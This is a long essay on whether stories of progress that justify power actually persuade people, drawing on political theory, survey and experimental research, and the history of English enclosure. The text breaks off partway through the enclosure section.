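However, scientists sometimes tell progress stories about themselves. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed much of America's wartime research, submitted a report to the president called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He argued that basic research would bring jobs, better health and national security, and that the government should pay for it while leaving scientists free to choose their own subjects. Because Bush was a powerful scientist arguing for scientists' independence and funding, the usual defence of expertise doesn't fully apply. Readers could see what penicillin had done, but they had less evidence that scientists would choose better subjects than elected officials would.

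### Whether suspicion is enough

Sleat thinks Aytac and Rossi move too quickly from suspicion to rejection. People with an interest in a conclusion don't always reason badly about it, so the interest alone only gives us grounds to look harder. He also points out that every hierarchy has some story that supports the people at the top, so if that is enough to fail the test, no hierarchy can pass.

Rossi accepts that most people who share his approach would welcome an argument against most hierarchies, and he says that Sleat's objection is really political. That is a fair reply to someone who just dislikes the result, but judging a particular progress story requires a test that some stories can pass. Aytac and Rossi's own first condition provides one, if the critic applies it strictly. A belief fails only if it is widespread because of the group's power, so it passes if people would have formed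 it anyway. A critic can check this by asking people who have seen the same results but don't depend on the owner, such as a doctor in the next town or workers who have left the mill.

Sleat also argues that nobody can identify motivated reasoning without first judging whether the belief is correct. When parents refuse to believe that their son takes drugs, we call it self-deception because the evidence shows that he does. If the evidence cleared him, we would say that they were right. A critic who accuses the powerful of motivated reasoning must therefore say what they got wrong. In Sleat's view, this is especially hard for moral judgements, because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a moral mistake.

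Rossi answers that a process can be unreliable even if it sometimes leads to the truth. In the mill towns, we can tell that owners are poor witnesses without knowing whether any particular owner is wrong. But somebody first had to establish that they are poor witnesses by comparing their statements with the facts in many towns. People can do this for claims about wages and output. It is much less clear how they would do it for the claim that fathers ought to rule, so Rossi's reply works better for progress stories than for Aytac and Rossi's own example.

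### Whether critics can leave morality out

Aytac and Rossi avoid moral standards because they suspect the powerful have helped shape those standards. They quote Geuss's remark that "ethics is usually dead politics", meaning that what now looks like plain morality may be left over from an old political victory. They accept that power also affects what people count as knowledge, but they think it affects morality more.

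Sleat replies that such a history is a reason to examine our moral ideas, but not to set them all aside. He doubts that knowledge is much further from power than morality is, since struggles over who counts as an expert are as old as politics. He adds that refusing to use morality is itself an ethical position. Rossi says that Sleat has misunderstood him, because people may still use moral values once they have checked where those values came from. On this reading, they disagree mainly about how much checking is necessary.

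In *Ideology and Suffering*, Ulrich (2025) draws on Adorno to raise two further problems for critics who avoid morality. He argues that they struggle both to explain why they object to self-justifying power and to describe how ideologies misuse moral ideas to justify senseless suffering.

Aytac and Rossi had already suggested an answer to the problem of motive. They discuss the political theorist Carole Pateman, who showed that men's power had shaped the idea that private life isn't political. She was presumably hostile to patriarchy, but her evidence would be just as good if she hadn't been.

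The problem of suffering is harder to answer. Charles Trevelyan was the Treasury official in charge of relief during the Irish famine, which killed about a million people. In 1848 he wrote that "a direct stroke of an all-wise and all-merciful Providence" had exposed the root of Ireland's social problems, and he expected improvement to follow. Aytac and Rossi could object that he was judging his own policy. But most readers will find it worse that he saw mercy in the famine, and they can't explain why that is wrong without saying something about mercy.

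Magaña (2025) extends the debate to animals in *Ideology, Red in Tooth and Claw*. Animals don't fit easily into groups A and B, because a pig can't come to believe that farming is good for it. The belief that people are entitled to eat pigs spreads only among people, many of whom benefit from it. Aytac and Rossi could still point out that farmers and food companies promote the belief, but they couldn't say that it spreads from the powerful to those under their power. Some progress stories also aren't told to their victims. The East India Company defended its rule to Parliament, not to Indians, and people who aren't born yet can't hear the promises made at their expense. In such cases the bias may matter a great deal even though the victims never adopt the belief.

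### When usefulness explains a belief

A story can help the owner without existing for that reason. Rain helps umbrella sellers, but that isn't why it rains. To explain something functionally is to claim that it exists, or lasts, because of its effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this would mean that effects come before their causes, unless some mechanism makes useful beliefs survive and others disappear.

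The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster complained in the 1980s that Marxists usually showed that a belief benefited the ruling class and assumed that this explained it. He thought they also had to show how the benefit kept the belief in place. He added that beliefs that grow out of an interest don't always serve it. An owner who would like his workers to be contented may come to believe that they are, and a strike will then take him by surprise.

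Michael Rosen made a broader objection in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996). Natural selection can explain why animals have useful features because huge numbers of animals compete and reproduce. Societies are few and don't have offspring in the same way, so Rosen saw no general reason to expect a society to produce the beliefs it needs. He also doubted that unjust societies need false beliefs to survive. Each worker may know that a general revolt would succeed, but also that if she revolts alone she will only lose her job.

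If Rosen is right, a progress story may do little to keep the powerful in place. Rossi thinks the story would still be worth tracing, because the groups that can spread their story widely are likely to be the powerful ones. He distinguishes stories that a powerful group is still promoting from those that have outlived their promoters. In some countries, for example, people still admire the family with a single male breadwinner, although few households can now live on one wage. Rossi admits that a society may have several competing stories, and that it may be hard to tell from them who has the most power.

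In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them to fly, without knowing how this had come about. Similarly, if stories that justify private profit spread wherever they would help owners, and fade wherever they wouldn't, we may conclude that their usefulness explains their success.

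Elster replied that such a pattern might have another cause. A boom, for instance, could make owners more powerful and people more optimistic about progress. The story would then be common wherever owners were strong, even if its usefulness to them had no effect on how many people believed it. The tax cuts that governments made during booms raise the same problem, and finding more cases of the pattern won't solve it.

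Cohen did think mechanisms mattered, and he suggested several, including deliberate planning, self-deception and a process like natural selection. He thought people produce all kinds of ideas fairly freely, and that a society then filters out those that don't suit it. For a particular progress story, a critic should be able to say who or what does the filtering.

### What does the filtering

In the simplest case, someone plans to spread the belief. The electricity companies knew what they wanted people to believe and paid to promote it, so historians can explain their campaign from its budget and correspondence.

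An owner can also influence what people hear by buying a newspaper or television station. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied what happened when Sinclair, a large American broadcaster with conservative owners, bought a group of local stations in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same areas, the stations Sinclair bought began to cover more national and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They didn't gain viewers, so the change was probably not a response to what the audience wanted.

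Funding can change what people hear even if it doesn't change anybody's mind. Suppose that half of 100 economists think a policy helps the public and half think it doesn't. A foundation gives grants to 80 per cent of those who support the policy and 20 per cent of those who don't, so 40 of the 50 economists with grants are supporters. If the foundation chooses again among these 50 in the same way, 32 of the remaining 34 will be supporters, or 94 per cent, and all of them may be sincere.

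Good evidence links funding to conclusions in medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies paid for by the makers of a drug or device reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The methods of these company-funded studies were no worse on most of the usual checks. The companies may have influenced the results in ways those checks miss, for example by choosing which treatments to compare.

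Promotion can work in the same way. In a 1996 television interview, the journalist Andrew Marr asked the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky how he could know that Marr was censoring himself. Chomsky said he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but that Marr wouldn't be sitting there if he believed something different. This may be true of many jobs, but it is an easy accusation to make, and Chomsky offered no evidence about Marr's career. To support it, someone would have to find equally able journalists with other opinions and see whether they had done worse.

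Sometimes nobody has lost a job or a grant, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1996 that selection can explain why something lasts even if no selection has ever taken place. A newspaper owner may never have dismissed an editor, because every editor has happened to like him. If he would dismiss one who didn't, his power helps to explain why friendly coverage continues, though not why it began. The evidence that he would do so has to come from how he treats people elsewhere in his business, or from what his editors expect him to do.

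These mechanisms may affect the powerful more than the people under them. Poorer people tend to spend less time in education and to trust experts less, so the message may mostly reach people who are already comfortable. People around a powerful man also have good reasons to flatter him. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote that on a plantation "reason is imprisoned", because the slaveholder never had to listen to anyone who could speak frankly. A mill owner whose managers all depend on him may likewise hear every week how much the town has gained.

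## Testing whether people believe the story and whether telling it works

Whether people believe a story that justifies power and whether telling it makes them more willing to accept that power are separate questions. A mill owner whose managers flatter him may confuse the two and conclude that his story has convinced the whole town. His weavers may believe that his ownership benefits them because their wages have gone up, and would have believed it even if he had never told them so. Or they may think the story is nonsense but keep quiet because a man who can get it into every newspaper could probably punish them for objecting.

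Neither question is about whether the weavers are right, or whether a belief that the owner's power has produced can be justified.

Writers on ideology have often assumed that oppressed people must believe what their rulers tell them, because they rarely revolt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument is circular. Theorists proposed the belief to explain why people don't revolt, so the lack of revolt can't also be the evidence that people hold it.

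### Whom the ruling ideas convince

In 1978 the British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie and Bryan Turner attacked what they called the dominant ideology thesis. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of their article, describes this as the claim that most societies have a ruling set of beliefs, which the lower classes absorb and which discourages them from radical dissent. Abercrombie and Turner thought the evidence suggested instead that the rulers believed the ruling ideas and the people under them mostly did not.

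They expanded the argument into a book with Stephen Hill in 1980. The book covers three periods, as Therborn explains in *The New Questions of Subjectivity*. In the Middle Ages, the Church never won the peasants over to its official beliefs, but its teaching on marriage and the family helped landowners settle who would inherit the land. In early industrial Britain, the owners had a new philosophy that justified sweeping away traditional authority, but very little of it entered working-class culture. After the Second World War, schools and broadcasters could reach nearly everybody, but the dominant class no longer agreed on a message. The owner of a small firm and the manager of a state industry wanted different things from the government.

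Abercrombie, Hill and Turner thought workers had obeyed mainly because they needed wages, which Marx called the "dull compulsion of economic relations". If that is right, a mill owner's speech at a manufacturers' dinner may matter more than the schoolbook he pays for, because the speech helps owners act together.

In his own 1980 book, Therborn also denied that people obey mainly because they believe in their rulers' right to rule. But he complained that Abercrombie, Hill and Turner defined the thesis in three different ways and never showed that the Marxists they named had held the version they refuted. Their historical evidence is also indirect, since a weaver could skip church every Sunday and still believe that the mill had made the town rich.

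Margaret Thatcher's government provided a more direct test. Looking back after a decade of what he called a movement for ideological renewal, Hill recognised that it seemed to challenge the book's conclusions. Thatcher told voters that lower taxes and private enterprise would make the whole country richer, and she won three general elections. But in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who wanted higher taxes and more spending on health, education and benefits rose from 32 per cent in 1983 to 54 per cent in 1990. Many people evidently moved away from her story while she was winning, so election victories are poor evidence that voters accept the winner's story of progress.

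### What people say when the landlord has left

The American political scientist James Scott spent two years, from 1978 to 1980, in a Malaysian rice-growing village of 70 households. In *Weapons of the weak*, he set out to show that Marxist ideas of false consciousness and Gramsci's idea of hegemony were wrong. The village suits this purpose because its story of progress was partly true. New irrigation let farmers grow two crops a year, and at first most families were better off. Then larger farmers began to hire combine harvesters, and poor families lost the wages they had earned by cutting and threshing rice.

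The larger farmers said that the machines were quicker and that labourers had become hard to find. The poor said among themselves that the rich had grown stingy. The favourite bad example among the rich was Razak, a poor man they considered a lazy cheat. Among the poor it was Haji Broom, a landowner who had built up his estate through hard-hearted moneylending. Nobody rebelled, but some of the poor took rice from the fields at night, and groups of women quietly tried to avoid planting for farmers who had hired a machine for the harvest.

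In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to the great lord and silently farts, Scott named what he had seen. The public transcript is what the powerful and the powerless say to each other directly, and a hidden transcript is what either group says when the other isn't there. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) calls the book less empirical than the village study but no less insightful.

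Scott also distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, people believe in the values that justify their low position. In the thin version, they only think that nothing can be done about it. He rejected the thick version and had doubts about the thin one. A progress story needs something like the thick version to succeed, since it is meant to convince listeners that the arrangement is good for them, while a story of necessity needs only the thin one.

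People don't always believe what they say in private, though. A weaver who praises the mill to its owner and curses it in the pub may be telling each audience what it wants to hear. People can also repeat a story in public without believing it, because it helps them make a demand. The American organiser Saul Alinsky advised radicals to make their enemies live up to their own rules, and workers can do this by quoting the owner's promise of prosperity when they ask for a rise.

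### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A few months before the Berlin Wall came down, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions had surprised nearly everyone. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

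A small change in one person's courage can decide whether a whole group protests. Suppose ten weavers all detest the mill owner. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first weaver protests, nobody follows, and the town looks contented. Now suppose one of the two who needed two companions becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins the first weaver, which brings in the next, and soon all ten are protesting. The weavers' opinion of the owner was the same in both cases, but a visitor would have thought him popular in the first and finished in the second.

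Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to Eastern Europe. He argued that by hiding their opposition, people had misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. He cited a poll of East Germans taken a few months after the Wall fell, in which 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and 5 per cent said they had expected it.

The theory's weakness is that nobody can look up what people privately thought in 1988. As Kuran recognised, former supporters of a government have good reasons to say after a revolution that they always opposed it. So we need a way to measure hidden opinions before a revolution happens.

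One way to test this is a list experiment. Researchers show half the participants three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which. The other half see the same three statements and a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent support the party, though no participant has been asked directly whether they do. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried this in China, in a study published in 2024. More than 90 per cent of people expressed support for the party when asked directly, but the list experiments gave estimates of between 50 and 70 per cent.

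List experiments are imprecise, and people may give lower counts for longer lists for reasons other than fear. Still, these results suggest that the usual surveys greatly exaggerate the party's support, though at least half the people probably do support it.

In an article published the same year as Kuran's, the political scientist Giuseppe Di Palma suggested that the rulers' own belief mattered most in Eastern Europe. In his view, communist parties were confident because they believed history was on their side, and they lost the will to defend their position when the results made this impossible to believe. His account fits well with Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's argument that ruling ideas hold the rulers together.

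### Staying quiet without being fooled

People may also see through a story, say so openly, and still do nothing, like Rosen's worker who knows that revolting alone would only get her fired. The philosopher Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, argued that most oppressive practices survive because acting together is hard, not because people are irrational or mistaken. He added that critics who attribute people's behaviour to delusion tend to insult those they want to help.

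A hypothetical mill with 100 weavers shows what he means. Each weaver who strikes loses £2 in pay and adds 5p to what the owner will eventually pay every weaver. If they all strike, each gains £5 and loses £2, for a net gain of £3. But whether or not the others strike, a weaver's own decision to join costs her £2 and brings her only 5p, so nobody strikes. The weavers all understand this, and a pamphlet exposing the owner's progress story wouldn't change what any of them gains or loses by striking.

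Barrett, in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, accepts that this explains many cases but denies that it makes beliefs irrelevant. He points out that people's choices depend on how they rank the outcomes and on which options they think they have, and a false story can distort either. In one of his examples, the police lie to two arrested friends so that each thinks the other is an enemy and informs on him. If they found out about the lie, they would care about each other's sentences again, and each would stay silent if he could trust the other to do the same.

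The same could happen at the mill. Weavers who would be ashamed to work while their friends were on strike might all strike if each were sure the others would too. But if the owner has persuaded them that only troublemakers want a strike, they may not feel that shame, and his story then does help keep them at work. He might also have convinced them that higher wages would close the mill. If they learn that his profits could easily cover the rise, they may decide that striking is worth the risk.

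*Ideology vs. Collective Action* argues that philosophers should stop trying to settle which explanation is right in general and examine each case on the evidence. Useful evidence includes what people do when dissent becomes easy. If they were quiet only because protest was dangerous or lonely, they should vote against the government as soon as they have a secret ballot. In June 1989 Poland's communist government allowed a partly free election, and the opposition movement Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Belief in the government's story can't have kept those voters quiet.

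The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar test for people who seem to have stopped wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If the fox would find the grapes sweet again as soon as somebody brought a ladder, then his belief that they were sour did little to stop him from getting them.

### Whether the disadvantaged defend the system

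Some psychologists think that many people at the bottom of society really accept the social order. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see the society they depend on as fair, just as they are motivated to think well of themselves. These motives are compatible for people who are doing well, but poor people can't easily think well of both themselves and a society that puts them last, and the conflict is uncomfortable.

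In 2003 Jost and colleagues predicted that poor people would sometimes relieve this discomfort by defending the system even more strongly than the rich do, which would make them especially receptive to an owner's story of progress. Several American surveys they reported seemed to support the prediction. Latinos with low incomes, for example, were more likely than richer Latinos to say that the government was run for the benefit of all. Low-income respondents were also more likely than high-income ones to say that large differences in pay were necessary to motivate people.

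The finding did not hold up well. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) tested it on two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The average effect was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction, with people of higher status seeing the system as more legitimate. Jost had expected the effect to be stronger in countries with more inequality and more civil liberties, where poor people might feel more responsible for putting up with their position. Brandt found little sign of this either.

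Later tests covered more countries. In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) asked people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst-off to the best-off in their country. In *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024) used income and education, and published their analysis plan in advance. In *Re-Examining Buchel et al.’s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*, Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) went back to a large survey that had seemed to support Jost.

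| Study | Participants | Who defended the system more |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 151,794, in the United States and worldwide | Usually people of higher status, or no real difference |
| Brandt and colleagues | 12,788, in 30 countries | People at the top of the ladder, by 15 per cent of the scale |
| Valdes and colleagues | 24,009, in 42 countries | Richer and better educated people, though only slightly (a coefficient of 0.06 for each) |
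| Owuamalam and colleagues | 48,802, in 28 countries | Often people of higher status, even in very unequal countries |

Disadvantaged people generally don't defend the system more than everybody else, but there are exceptions. In New Zealand, Asians and Pacific Islanders have rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans have, though they didn't view the political system as a whole any more favourably. Owuamalam and colleagues also found that the gap in support for the system between high- and low-status people was sometimes smaller where inequality was greater.

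This result is narrower than it may seem, because Jost's prediction can fail even when most of the governed believe the story. It would fail, for example, if 80 per cent of owners and 60 per cent of weavers believed the mill benefits everyone. To know whether the governed accept a story, we need to know the level of their belief as well as how it compares with that of other groups. People in Brandt and colleagues' samples mildly disagreed, on average, that their society was fair, scoring -0.64 on the main scale, which ran from -3 to 3. However, most of them were students, and they tended to place themselves above the middle of the ladder.

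Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears offer another explanation of why some disadvantaged people defend the system. They argue that people support it out of self-interest, because they expect their own group to rise within it in the long run, and that no separate motive to justify the system is needed. This sounds much more like the response a progress story is meant to produce. Brandt and colleagues found that, among people of low social status, those who believed in social mobility also tended to see the system as more legitimate. But we can't tell from the survey which belief came first, and someone who already thinks society is fair may assume that people can get ahead in it.

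Valdes and colleagues found another sign of self-interest. People on the left and right both defended the system more when their own side was in government. The researchers also suggest that poor people may accept a government that has recently lifted many of its citizens out of extreme poverty, as China's and Vietnam's have, simply because they have gained from it. This is close to performance legitimacy, and it doesn't depend on anyone telling a story of progress.

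All these surveys ask about society as a whole, with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair". A weaver could agree with that and still think this particular owner was no use to anybody.

### What propaganda changes

To learn whether telling a story works, researchers have to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't. Daniel Mattingly and colleagues did this in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), randomly assigning more than 6,000 people in 19 countries to four groups. One group watched videos from China's state media, another watched American government broadcasts, a third watched some of each, and a fourth watched nature films. The Chinese videos came from the television network CGTN and the American ones from Voice of America and its sister networks, according to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*,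 a news article about the experiment.

The Chinese videos tell a progress story, and people who watched them became more likely to think that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 54 per cent of those who saw the Chinese videos preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw only nature films. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 percentage points, perhaps because most people already preferred it. Opinion among people who saw both kinds still moved towards China, but by less.

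An effect of 38 points is enormous, but the conditions made a large effect more likely. Many participants knew very little about China. In the group that saw only nature films, 43 per cent thought it was a democracy and 48 per cent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Participants answered soon after watching, and they could prefer the Chinese system without having to live under it. The experiment shows that a story about growth and competence can impress foreigners, which matters for China's standing abroad, but it is weaker evidence about why people in China obey.

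In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips with nationalist messages from television dramas, newscasts and official social media accounts. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and some of the hostility lasted up to a week. But they didn't measurably improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or make them less willing to protest. The clips were about national pride rather than prosperity, so a story of progress might have done better.

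Schools have much longer to influence people. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks in some provinces earlier than in others. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students from the same province who had started high school before and after the change, and used the other provinces to account for differences between age groups. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets, all of which the government had wanted.

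The government had also hoped the books would change students' views about the environment and ethnic minorities, but Cantoni and colleagues found no clear effect. The evidence that the books changed students' behaviour was mixed. Students at China's most prestigious university may also be unusually good at learning from a textbook what they are expected to say, though the survey was anonymous.

Propaganda can work without convincing anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students and reported in 2015 that those who knew the official messages best were no more satisfied with the government than others. But they were more likely to think it was strong, and less willing to take part in dissent. A government that can make people memorise its slogans shows that it also has the means to punish those people. The weavers who read the same article in every newspaper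 may draw a similar conclusion about the mill owner.

### The road and the speech about the road

Rulers usually tell a progress story about something they have built or paid for, so it is easy to credit the story with support that the benefit has won. To separate the two effects, a hypothetical government could build roads in half of its towns, then send ministers to make speeches about progress in half of the towns with roads and half of those without. A year later, it could ask people in all the towns whether they support it.

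| | No speeches | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No road | 40% | 43% |
| New road | 50% | 60% |

Towns that got both a road and speeches scored 20 points higher than towns that got neither. Speeches alone added 3 points and a road alone added 10. The other 7 came from having the two together, perhaps because people are readier to believe a speech about progress when they can see some, or because the speech reminded them whom to thank. A minister who compares only the towns that got both with the towns that got neither may wrongly attribute the 20 points to his speeches.

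The best-known real case is the German motorways. *Highway to Hitler*, by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, compares districts where Hitler's government had started to build motorways with districts where it hadn't. It measures how the vote changed between November 1933, when Germans could vote only for or against a list of Nazi-approved candidates, and August 1934, when about 90 per cent approved Hitler's taking over the powers of the president. Opposition fell in the motorway districts relative to the others.

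The first stretch of motorway the Nazis built didn't open until May 1935, so drivers had no new motorway to use before then, and few Germans owned a car anyway. The building sites did provide some jobs, but Voigtländer and Voth think they mattered largely as a visible sign that the new government got things done, after years in which its predecessors had seemed helpless. If so, the motorways won support by making the government's story of progress easier to believe.

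But the comparison doesn't measure how much the story did by itself, or how much it added to the effect of a road. Newspapers and radio praised the motorways all over Germany, so people in both kinds of district had heard about them. In terms of the table, Voigtländer and Voth compared the two towns with speeches, which shows only what a road adds to a speech. Neither vote was free, so some of the people who stopped voting no near a building site may have been frightened rather than impressed. However, Voigtländer and Voth compared changes over time, which removes the effect of any fear that was always greater in some districts.

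Two other studies tested whether political messages win support. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert examined several hundred of Hitler's public speeches from before he took power, and reported in 2018 that they had done little to increase the Nazi vote. His words on their own seem to have been less persuasive than his reputation as a speaker suggests. In the United States, Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood studied how members of Congress claim credit for government spending in their districts. They found in 2012 that these messages won support, and that voters responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money. So telling people about a benefit can add to the support the benefit itself wins, even if the sum is small.

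### Growth or fairness

People who support the arrangement that a progress story defends may do so for another reason. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva asked large samples of Americans how they thought income and estate taxes affected the economy, who gained or lost from them, and what was fair. If the usual story about tax cuts for the rich were persuasive, people who thought high taxes harmed growth should have been the ones who opposed them.

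People's support for higher taxes on the rich was associated mostly with their views about fairness, who would benefit, and whether they trusted the government with the money, and less with their beliefs about the economy. Republicans and Democrats disagreed on all of these points, including the economic effects. People may therefore say that a tax hurts growth because they already dislike it.

Stantcheva checked this experimentally by showing some participants short instructional videos. One explained how taxes can discourage people from working and investing, another explained how taxes redistribute income, and a third covered both and the trade-off between them. The redistribution video and the combined video made people more favourable to progressive taxes, while the video on work and investment had no significant effect.

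Her results suggest that proving that tax cuts for the rich don't raise growth may change few minds. Many supporters of the cuts think the rich have earned their money and should be allowed to keep it, so they would support the cuts even without the claim about growth. The same could be true of a weaver who accepts the mill owner's profits because the owner built the mill himself.

However, taxing the rich is an old debate, and most Americans had heard both sides many times. A story about growth might have more influence on a new issue, where people haven't yet decided what is fair. Participants in the 19-country experiment, who knew very little about China, were easier to persuade.

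### What to ask for before blaming the story

To say that a progress story keeps a power in place is to make a causal claim, and anyone who makes it should be able to say whom the story reached and what those people would have done without it. Opinion polls are a start if people could answer safely. Otherwise, researchers need a list experiment, a secret ballot or long fieldwork like Scott's two years in the village to find out what people think.

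The next step is to compare people who heard the story with people who didn't, when both groups had received the same benefits. The comparison should measure opinion some weeks later, because a video's brief effect on opinion won't protect a government through hard times. It should also measure behaviour, such as whether people strike, vote or pay their taxes. Cantoni and colleagues' study of textbooks meets most of these requirements better than the other studies, but its evidence on behaviour is the least certain.

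Even if a story is shown to change behaviour, that change may not be what keeps the power in place. If the weavers are quiet because there is no other work in the valley, winning them over changes very little. The people whose belief matters may be the managers, the police or the bankers, as Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would expect, and researchers have seldom run experiments on them. The strongest evidence would be a case where the story failed and the power then weakened, while wages, fear and the difficulty of organising stayed the same. In Eastern Europe in 1989, the story failed and the governments fell, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also made it clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them.

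The same standard applies to an owner who cites his workers' contentment as proof that they accept his position. If he had mills in several towns, he could stop his newspaper in half of them for a year, keep wages the same everywhere, and then let all the workers vote in secret on whether they would rather run the mills themselves.

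## A historical case: enclosure and improvement in England

Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts, most of them between 1750 and 1850, that turned shared English farmland into separate private farms. The landowners who asked for these acts said that enclosure would increase food production and so benefit the whole nation. Historians have argued about the results ever since, and the surviving records are good enough to check each claim separately.

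### How an act enclosed a village

Before enclosure, farmers in a typical village grew their crops in three large open fields. Each farmer's land lay in narrow strips scattered across all three, and a village court decided what to sow and when. After the harvest, people with grazing rights turned their animals onto the stubble. Villagers also used a common to graze animals, cut turf for fuel and dig stone or clay for building. Some had a legal right to use the common, usually because it came with a piece of land or a particular cottage, while others had no such right but had never been stopped.

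Neighbours could always swap strips of land and fence off what they had, but enclosing a whole parish used to require the agreement of every landowner. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) explain in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* how Parliament made this easier. The main landowners hired a lawyer to draft a bill and sent it to Parliament with a petition. From 1774 they also had to put a notice on the church door on three Sundays in late summer. A committee of MPs, usually from the same county or the next one, checked the bill and heard objections. If the bill passed, the commissioners it named, usually three, heard everybody's claims, divided the land and abolished the common rights.

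Parliament usually expected the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land, measured by value, to consent to an enclosure. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) shows how few people that could be. In its example, a squire owns 800 already fenced acres, while 100 cottagers and small farmers share 200 acres of open field and a common of 1,000 acres. The squire has four fifths of the privately owned land, so his consent alone is enough to divide the common. Hammond and Hammond admit that the example is extreme. But in every parish, people who only rented a cottage with common rights had no say, and neither did people who used the common without a legal claim.

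The landowners shared the costs of enclosure in proportion to their holdings. Over the whole period, these costs averaged at least £12 an acre, including fences and new roads. A farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, nearly five times what such a farm earned in a year, so some small owners probably had to sell. The commissioners gave each owner compact land in place of his strips and rights. They often gave land to the owner of the tithes as well, in return for his claim to a tenth of the parish's produce, and the other owners commonly paid for his fences. After the enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish.

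### The story of improvement

John Locke gave the best-known argument for cultivating unused land in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought that people come to own land by working on it, and that this takes nothing from anyone else, because cultivated land produces far more than wild land. A man who lives off ten cultivated acres when he would have needed a hundred wild ones "may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind". Locke was thinking largely of America, and colonists used arguments like his to justify taking land from Native Americans. He said English commons were different because the law had left them common by agreement. Nobody could enclose any part of them without the consent of all the other commoners, which was a much stricter condition than Parliament later set.

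A century after Locke, people who wanted to enclose the commons still made his argument about output but dropped his condition about consent. In 1793 Parliament began to fund the Board of Agriculture, a society for promoting better farming. Its president was Sir John Sinclair, and its secretary was Arthur Young, a famous writer on farming. Britain was at war with France, and people feared famine. Sinclair traced the idea of common land to a "barbarous state of society" before farming, and in 1803 he urged his countrymen to "subdue Finchley Common" as they had subdued Malta. A supporter of enclosing Otmoor, near Oxford, said that God had not created the earth "to lie waste for feeding a few geese".

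The improvers also said that losing the commons would be good for the poor. John Billingsley, who reported on Somerset for the Board, thought that a labourer who owned a cow or two acquired "a habit of indolence" from wandering after them. A Mr Bishton, reporting on Shropshire in 1794, was more candid about the benefit to employers. He complained that using common land gave labourers "a sort of independence", and said that without it they would "work every day in the year".

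Young had no doubts at first. In the 1770s Young, in *Political arithmetic*, counted the objections to enclosure among the "absurdities that never die".

The story is that farms produced more, that enclosure was the reason, and that everyone benefited. It also implies that the large landowners needed the power to overrule their neighbours, and that no other arrangement would have done as well.

### Whether enclosure grew more food

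In 1808 Young compared Childersley and Hardwicke, two Cambridgeshire parishes separated only by a hedgerow. He reported 24 bushels of wheat an acre in enclosed Childersley and 16 in open Hardwicke, on similar soil, according to an earlier version of the study by Heldring and colleagues. The enclosed parish's yield was 50 per cent higher, but Young believed in enclosure and could have chosen a pair that supported his view.

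Heldring and colleagues compared wheat yields in about 3,600 parishes, using a survey from the 1830s. Yields were only about 4 per cent higher in the parishes that had enclosed by act of Parliament. The researchers think this understates the effect of enclosure, because many of the other parishes had already enclosed much of their land privately.

To get around this, Heldring and colleagues looked for something that made an act more likely but was unrelated to the quality of the land. Committees of local MPs seem to have differed in how strictly they applied the rules. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had succeeded. Where this share was high, a parish could expect a more lenient committee. Suppose that where the share is 10 points higher, 7 more parishes in every hundred enclose and average yields are 3 per cent higher.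 If lenient committees affect yields only through enclosure, those 7 parishes must account for the whole difference, so enclosure raised their yields by a little over 40 per cent on average.

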